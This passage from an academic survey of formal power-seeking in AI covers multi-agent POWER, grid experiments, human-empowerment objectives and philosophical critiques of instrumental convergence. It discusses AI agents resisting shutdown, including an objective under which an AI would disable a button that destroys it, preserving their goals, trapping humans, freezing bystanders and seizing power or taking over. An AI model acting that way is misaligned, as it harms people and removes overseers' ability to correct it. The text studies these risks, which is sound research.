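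In one game, two players get 3 points each if both choose X, but either could then cut the other's score to 0 by switching to Z. A player who chooses Y gets 2 points whatever the other does. Suppose we subtract from each player's score λ times the other player's power over them. Then X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so Y is better when λ is above 1/3.

### POWER in games

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, extends POWER to games in which all players act once, at the same time. Each player has a goal, drawn at random, and a strategy that says how to act for each goal. To find a player's POWER, we hold the other players' strategies fixed, find the greatest reward the player could expect for each of its goals, and average over the goals:

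$$\mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i})\mid t_i\right]\right].$$

Here tᵢ is player i's goal, aᵢ its action, a₋ᵢ the other players' actions and rᵢ its reward. The other players follow their strategies in σ. Player i's own strategy does not affect its POWER.

Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first gets a point if the coins match, and the second gets a point if they differ, so the rewards always add up to 1.

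| | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The first always shows heads, the second tosses its coin | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both toss their coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the top row, each player could be sure of winning, given how the other plays. If the second player starts tossing its coin, its own POWER stays at 1, but the first player's falls by half because the second player has become unpredictable.

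Stavrianos proves that in any constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, their POWER adds up to at least that number. The two are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. This is because a player's POWER is at least its expected reward under the current strategies, and the two are equal only if it is already playing as well as it can. The expected rewards add up to the constant, so any excess comes from players who could do better.

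Stavrianos takes this to suggest a general principle of "power-scarcity": when one player gains POWER, another tends to lose it. A commenter found the result obvious, since not everyone can win such a game. Turner replied that he had first expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did, which the top two rows of the table disprove. The theorem fixes the total only at equilibrium, and it doesn't determine how the players share it.

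It also assumes that the players' interests are completely opposed. For players with identical rewards, Stavrianos suspected that everyone's POWER would be as high as possible. This requires coordination as well as shared goals. Suppose two friends want to meet at either of two cafés, and each chooses by tossing a coin. Neither can do better by changing only their own plan, so this is an equilibrium, but each has a POWER of 1/2 when it could be 1. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesises a more general relationship between how well players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is, with completely opposed interests and identical rewards as the limiting cases.

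### Two agents on a grid

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, study environments in which two agents act over many steps. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. Extending POWER to this case is difficult because the best that each agent can do depends on what the other does, and there may be several equilibria. They avoid the problem by having the agents learn in a fixed order:

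1. They draw a goal for the human and a goal for the AI.
2. The human learns the best policy for its goal while the AI moves at random.
3. They freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the best response to it.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average the results.

The human's POWER in state s is then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_H(s,\gamma\mid\pi_H,\pi_A)-R_H(s)\right],$$

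where π_H and π_A are the policies the two agents have learned. The AI's POWER has the same form, with its own values and rewards. Because the AI's policy is the best response to the human's, its POWER is ordinary POWER in an environment that contains the human. The human's is closer to POWER relative to pol, since it depends on policies that were best before the AI learned anything. The order of learning represents an AI that learns much faster than people do, so the AI's dominance is an assumption of the experiment and not a finding.

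Two correlations measure how far the agents agree. The correlation between the rewards that their goals assign to the same state measures the alignment of their final goals. The correlation between their POWER across all states measures the alignment of their instrumental goals, meaning how far the same positions are useful to both. If the two agents always have the same goal, both correlations are 1. In that case, on a 3×3 grid, the human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the centre.

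When the two agents' goals were unrelated (a reward correlation of 0), the correlation between their POWER in the same grid was about −0.5. On average, positions that were good for one agent were bad for the other. This conflict disappeared only when the reward correlation reached about 0.2.

Harris and simonsdsuo then used a maze with 31 open cells, again with unrelated goals. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

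| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

There is some conflict even when the agents can share a cell and walk straight through each other, because a goal in these experiments gives a separate reward to every *pair* of positions. Each agent's reward therefore depends on where the other one is.

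Suppose the human makes a single move to either of two cells and stays there. If the AI has only one cell to go to, the human gets the better of two rewards and has a POWER of 2/3, while the AI has 1/2. If the AI can also choose between two cells, its POWER rises to 2/3, because it knows the human's policy and can take the better of two rewards. The human's POWER falls to 0.617, because it doesn't know which cell the AI will choose and has to compare two average rewards. The human loses POWER because the AI has become harder to predict, even though the AI isn't working against it.

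The maze results for short-sighted agents fit this explanation. With the human in the same place, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it has more possible moves. If each agent cared only about its own position, the human's POWER would depend only on where the human was, and the AI's only on where the AI was, so the correlation across all 961 pairs of positions would be exactly 0. The conflict in the left column of the table therefore depends on the choice of goals.

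When the agents can't share a cell, they can get in each other's way. Short-sighted agents both have less POWER when they stand side by side, so both benefit from staying apart, and the correlation between their POWER is less negative. For far-sighted agents the correlation is more negative, because the AI has the most POWER where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human has relatively little there. Harris and simonsdsuo saw no sign of this at discount rates below about 0.9, and then it appeared fairly abruptly. An AI that didn't care where the human was would gain much less from setting such a trap.

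### Whether seeking POWER disempowers others

In their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents in the environment, but they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. They cite experiments in which agents that minimised a human's empowerment acted as adversaries and agents that maximised it were helpful, but those agents had the human's empowerment as their objective.

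The grid experiments give the conjecture some support in very small worlds. They show that the AI's best positions can be bad for the human even when their goals are unrelated. They don't show how often the AI would take up those positions, because the correlation weights every pair of positions equally, including pairs the agents would never reach. No theorem establishes in which environments the correlation will be negative.

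An AI can also disempower people without gaining anything for itself. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help a simulated user in 5×5 grids that also contained a bystander. They measured how much influence the bystander's actions had over the next three steps, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence:

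| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective mattered most when the assistant could do the most. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant that increases the user's empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to freeze the bystander.

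These percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In some layouts, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. It would not count if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for disempowerment. Suppose the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander more often than the reference assistant does. If the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. This result is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't identify the environments in which such losses will occur.

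One possible remedy is to train the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this improved the bystander's position in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved fewer of their goals as a result.

### Measuring and protecting human power

Another approach is to measure people's power directly and make it the AI's objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* for an AI that does not know what the people around it want. In their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they derive a revised version of the measure largely from axioms.

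The revised version is the measure compared with empowerment earlier. In symbols, a person's power in bits is

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Each goal g is a set of states, and C_g is the probability that the person would reach one of them, discounted for delay. This probability depends on how the person, the AI and other people would act. The 2026 paper recommends setting the exponent ζ to 2. In the gate example, if we ignore the delay and treat each place as a goal, Ben has 1.58 bits when the gate is open and 0 when it is locked. An AI deciding whether to lock the gate would therefore leave it open, whereas Ann's POWER gave her no reason to prefer either action.

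This measure differs from POWER in more than whose power it measures. No goal can dominate the total by having very large rewards, because each C_g lies between 0 and 1. The measure also allows for people's mistakes, so adding options can reduce a person's power, which never happens with POWER. For a person who chooses somewhat at random, the best number of options is about

$$\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1},$$

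where β describes how reliably the person picks the option they want. With ζ at 2 and β at 3, this is 19 options. A person with those 19 options would pick the right one only 53% of the time, and with ζ at 2 the figure stays close to half for any more reliable chooser too. Many people would prefer a shorter menu and fewer mistakes.

Like POWER, the measure can count luck as power. The 2026 axioms require only that every state belongs to at least one goal, so goals can overlap. Someone stuck forever in a state that satisfies two goals then has 1 bit of power despite having no choice. The 2025 version suggests choosing goals so that every possible course of events fulfils exactly one, which avoids the problem.

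To combine the power of several people, the 2026 paper uses

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where I_h is the power of person h and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. If one of them loses that bit, no increase in the other's power can make up for it. With ξ at 2, even unlimited increases for three other people who had 1 bit each would not be enough. The AI then favours actions that keep this total high over time, without always choosing the one with the highest score, because the measure may leave out something important.

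Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from their goal. The robot wasn't given the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a world with one person and one obvious obstacle.

An AI with this objective could still seek power. According to the 2026 paper, the AI would usually let people pause it, unless it expected them to do so too often or thought they depended on it too much. But it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also gain more power than the people it was helping, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people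 are gaining power too.

The 2026 paper leaves the question of how people affect one another's power to future work. If Ann locks the gate, the measure reflects Ben's loss of power, but it does not separately measure Ann's power over him.

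## What a verdict of power-seeking supports

If an action seeks power by Definition 5.6, an agent could on average achieve more of the chosen goals after it than after the alternative. People who worry about power-seeking machines also want to know whether a capable agent would take the action and whether anyone would be harmed as a result. Answering either question requires further steps of argument, and philosophers have challenged each step.

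### From useful to pursued

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that certain things are useful for a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad both accept that the first claim may be true but deny that it implies the second.

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow's reasons, time and risk, would deter even someone with no scruples, whereas Thorstad's robbery is quick and safe, so only his other goals deter him.

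Some of Gallow's colleagues have replied that the downsides of acquiring resources would be much smaller for a superintelligent machine. He answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is already assuming something about its desires. If all it wants is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time spent gathering resources is a downside. His answer seems right about time but less so about risk, since a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

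In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) considers the related objection that most people don't seem very hungry for power. He agrees that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but says most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In his view, whether an agent pursues power depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals, so we may learn little from human restraint about an agent that can get power easily.

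In the theory of Turner and colleagues, POWER measures usefulness, while optimality probability is closer to pursuit. The detour example showed that the two can give conflicting results, so a verdict under Definition 5.6 supports only the claim about usefulness. If we put Thorstad's scruples into his reward function, it assigns very low rewards to every state where he has robbed the bank, and his optimal policy is to stay honest. Those states can still have high POWER, because POWER is an average over goals, many of which lack his scruples.

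Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, so Bostrom needs an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin considers accounts based on raising the probability of success and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither kind implies that agents with almost any goal have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Definition 5.6 makes its comparison explicit by always specifying an alternative, but a difference in average attainable reward does not by itself give any particular agent a reason to act.

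### Agents with random desires

Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit directly. He grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, will have desires, and that we should treat them as drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks which choices she is more likely to make.

Sia's desires give each possible outcome a score. Gallow assumes that all outcomes have the same expected score, that each score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and that the scores are independent of one another. Sia takes the act with the highest expected score. For most of his results, Gallow also assumes that an outcome includes what Sia did to bring it about, so no two acts can lead to the same outcome.

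In any one-off decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If she has to choose once between switching herself off and seizing a power station, each has a probability of 1/2.

With n acts to choose from, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. An act beats any one rival with probability 1/2. If it has beaten some rivals, it probably has a high score and is therefore more likely to beat the others. Its chance of beating all n − 1 rivals is therefore at least the product of n − 1 halves. This lower bound is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, but only about 0.2% for ten.

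Sia may be more likely to choose some acts than others, and Gallow finds three such biases. The first is that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected score averages over its possible outcomes, so an act with many possible outcomes seldom has an extreme score and is seldom the best or the worst. Suppose scores are normally distributed, two acts each have one certain outcome, and a third leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability. The third act is best 26% of the time, and each of the others 37%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. He suspects that improving one's own abilities leaves more to chance, because the results are hard to predict.

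Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and could first change her desires so that she would choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two outcomes. If she changes them, she gets a single outcome, *a* with altered desires. If the scores of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two thirds of the time. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's position, which is only that agents will tend to preserve their desires in many decisions.

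The third bias, the one closest to POWER, is that Sia tends to choose acts that allow her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the offers stop once she accepts one. The first day's prize has a one in ten chance of being the best, so she waits on the first day with probability 9/10. In the candy graph, the same reasoning gives waiting a probability of 2/3, matching Turner and colleagues' model for a very patient agent with uniform goals.

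### Separate outcomes and shared states

The two models give the same result for the candy graph because each route ends in a different place, but their results differ when routes reach the same place. In the detour example, Turner and colleagues' model gives *north-east* the same reward by either route, and the direct route is better for two thirds of goals. If we count only the route and the place where the agent settles, Gallow's approach gives five unrelated outcomes, three of which begin by going north, so Sia goes north with probability 3/5.

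Gallow distinguishes outcomes by how they came about because an agent that loves calculating digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculations to take over more computers, and we shouldn't rule that out in advance. But he also treats the scores of these outcomes as unrelated, which is a strong assumption. Like the student who records every action in a blog, Sia never reaches the same state through two different histories. Someone who likes chocolate usually likes it however they came by it. Without such regularity in desires, money would be much less useful, because wanting a house wouldn't make someone any more likely to want a house bought with their earnings. The assumption that scores are unrelated accounts for some of the disagreement between Gallow and his opponents, but his result that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two one-off acts does not depend on it.

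Gallow denies that the third bias is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same offer again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with playing, so Sia is more likely to play. If the game allows at most two rounds and scores are normally distributed, she plays the first round about 64% of the time. An act can allow more choices without guaranteeing them, and in this game it also risks her survival, which Bostrom expected agents to protect.

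The example is also awkward for Definition 5.6. Suppose that being safe and being dead are terminal states, that the game can go on indefinitely, and that Sia is very patient and has uniformly distributed goals. While she is in the game she can reach either terminal state, by taking the safe option or by playing until she dies. Being in the game therefore has a POWER of 2/3, while each terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. Pulling the trigger leads to an expected POWER of 5/6 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 1/2, or about 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the safe option, so it counts as power-seeking under the definition.

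This verdict depends on the safe option leaving Sia nothing further to choose. If she could settle in any of four states after taking it, the safe option would have a POWER of 0.80 and playing would have 0.78, so taking the safe option would be power-seeking. Most agents that stay alive have far more than four options. Even in the original version, playing is optimal only for the half of goals that rank being dead above being safe, because in this model being safe is the same state whenever Sia reaches it.

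Gallow also doubts that any of the three biases would lead Sia to exterminate humanity. A future without people might offer her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. Attacking people might also leave more to chance than leaving them alone, because its success would depend on how they responded. And a bias can make one act more likely than another while both remain unlikely. If asked for a number between one and a billion, Gallow is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he will almost certainly pick neither. Gallow also says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so he can't say how often each bias would matter.

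### From most goals to this agent

Thorstad objects that even if most goals favour an action, that fact is "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearranged versions of them. In his example, taken from Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut down for good or enter a room on its left or right. Neither room has an exit. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can stay in any inner state except one on the left, which it must leave at once.

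The agent values shutdown at 3, each inner state on the left at 2, each inner state on the right at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. If we swap shutdown's value with that of an inner state on the right, the agent goes right, and swapping with one on the left sends it left. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight values among the states. For a very patient agent, shutdown is strictly the best choice in 321 of them, or 19%.

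Thorstad does not dispute counts of this kind, but he asks why they should affect our expectations about an agent that has the original values. They would if the agent could easily have had rearranged values instead, so that its acceptance of shutdown was a matter of luck. He compares the agent with himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could write down the reverse values, but he didn't come close to having them. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one than before.

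The best reply is that the count represents our ignorance of what an agent wants. Tarsney explains that an observer can treat an agent's goal as random for lack of information, without believing that agents get their goals by chance. He adds that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, and that developers will find it hard to be sure of an AI system's goals before they deploy it. If both claims are true, and most goals favour some behaviour, then we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new system will lack that behaviour. We may know much less about what a training process has produced than about Thorstad, because we know a great deal about his upbringing and about people like him.

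A simple model shows how much the count contributes. Suppose that with probability q, training produces a goal that accepts shutdown, and that otherwise it produces a goal that is as good as random, for which shutdown is the best of ten equally likely options. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then

$$0.9\,(1-q).$$

This is 45% if q is 0.5 and 0.9% if q is 0.99. With a thousand options instead of ten, these figures rise only to about 50% and 1%. The percentage depends almost entirely on q, and the theorems give no information about q.

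Thorstad expects q to be high. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of his critique, he objects that the theorems leave out the choices AI designers make, which are what we would need to know about. He also thinks that language models understand morality well enough to avoid crude mistakes about what people want. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

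Carlsmith would not find this reassuring, because he expects capable systems to understand what people want and thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. Training can leave a system with a goal that merely accompanied good behaviour, as it did with the CoinRun agent. In one experiment he describes, researchers evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees gave shelter from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. GPT-4o's answer to a hypothetical question is evidence that it understands what people want, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the opportunity.

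Thorstad's other point is harder to dismiss. An AI system that valued green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goal, but that wouldn't make it dangerous. To predict disaster, we have to argue that training will miss the intended goal by a wide margin, producing a system that hardly minds disempowering people or has another goal strong enough to outweigh its objections. In the simple model above, every miss is complete. If most misses are small, the true probability of avoiding shutdown could be far lower than 0.9(1 − q).

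### From seeking POWER to seeking power over people

Even an agent that is certain to seek POWER may be harmless. Thorstad points out that agents have more POWER when they are better placed to achieve their goals, and an agent could want to be better placed to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. A hospital that raises money for a new wing seeks power in this sense.

A verdict of power-seeking also doesn't establish how much power an agent would seek, because Definition 5.6 sets no minimum margin. Thorstad notes that he very much hopes his employer will pay him every month, but that far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. He argues that the case for catastrophe depends on agents seeking that much power. Under uniform goals, an agent that can already choose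 among a thousand final states has almost no POWER left to gain, so it would accept hardly any risk to gain total control. An agent whose goal was to get ever more of something might accept a great deal of risk.

Turner and colleagues use their theorems to support a claim about resisting shutdown, but they present harm to other agents only as a conjecture. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try.

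Carlsmith's argument uses a narrower notion of power-seeking. He informally defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent with many kinds of objective in a given environment, and refers readers to Turner and colleagues for a formal version. But he worries about *misaligned* power-seeking, meaning active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of a problem with the system's objectives. As an example of a harmful system that does not seek power, he describes one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. The table extends this example, assuming that extra computers would increase the system's options.

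| What the grid system does | More POWER than the alternative? | Power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies only one town | Not necessarily | No |
| Accepts extra computers that its operators offer | Yes | No, because they intended it |
| Hacks into other computers to supply its favoured town better | Yes | Yes |
| Accidentally disables its own off-switch | Yes | No, because it made no effort to |
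| Gives up everything else it controls to seize one power station | Not necessarily | Yes |

Neither notion includes the other. If an action increases POWER, an agent with a faulty objective might have a use for it. We would still have to show that the system's objective is faulty, that the system is pursuing it by planning, and that nobody intended the result. Carlsmith treats the link between faulty objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, training might give systems a habit of never considering plans that involve grabbing power, though he thinks such a habit would be fragile. The link is also only one part of an argument with six premises. In 2021 he estimated a probability of about 5% that all six would hold by 2070, ending in existential catastrophe, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

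Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, trace much of the confusion to the word "power". They distinguish control over resources that matter to humanity, the ability to achieve one particular goal whatever happens, and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. POWER measures the last. If the distribution contains only the agent's actual goal, POWER comes close to measuring the ability to achieve that goal. The threat to people comes from control over resources, which POWER measures only where such control is useful for many goals.

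The presidency of the United States brings enormous control over people and resources, but it would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI system to position itself so that its plans still work when something unexpected happens, which need not involve seizing anything. A machine that wanted to calculate π might decide that capturing chip factories was too fragile a plan, and instead help maintain a healthy economy that could make better chips. Or it might need huge amounts of a raw material that people also need. They conclude that we can't tell which is more likely without knowing the system's goal, and put the chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%.

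*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) also questions the assumption that an AI system's model of the world would resemble ours. POWER depends on how we divide the world into states, so if a machine divides it differently, the things it finds useful may not be the things people depend on. It could then stay out of our way, but it could also destroy something we need without representing the loss.

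Tarsney describes three ways in which a superhuman agent's pursuit of power could end in catastrophe. The agent might succeed and leave humanity disempowered, which could itself be a catastrophe. It might use its power to achieve a final goal that is terrible for people. Or killing or enslaving people might be the best way for it to get power. Tarsney defends only the premise that agents have some default tendency to seek power. He is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, because it's unclear how hard it will be to give machines the goals we intend.

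Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, looks closely at the step from powerful machines to powerless people. He simply assumes that AI systems will gain great power, although his own guess is that they won't seek it insatiably. He distinguishes three results for people:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves.
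- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

Bales argues that one party's gain in power must be another's loss if power means domination, which always has a victim, but not if it means the ability to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. The case for expecting machines to seek power concerns the ability to get things done. Concluding from it that people must lose whatever power machines gain confuses the two meanings. A gain in POWER doesn't imply a loss for others either, as the example of Ann and Ben showed.

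Gaining the ability to do things can still hurt others indirectly. A machine might take scarce resources or make the physical world harder for people to live in. It might also seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales thinks these motives would apply most clearly to machines of middling ability. A weak machine couldn't control people, and a vastly more capable one would have little use for their labour, and they would pose little threat to it. Even a machine in between might do better by trading with people than by using force, since force invites retaliation.

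The scope of the machine's goal also matters. A system whose goal is to give good advice on one share trade within the next minute has little reason to influence who runs civilisation. If the goal is instead to make as much money as possible, for ever, the system might treat even slight human interference as a threat and try to direct the whole economy towards that goal. Both systems could take the same power-seeking action today, such as obtaining another computer, and both would receive the same verdict under Definition 5.6.
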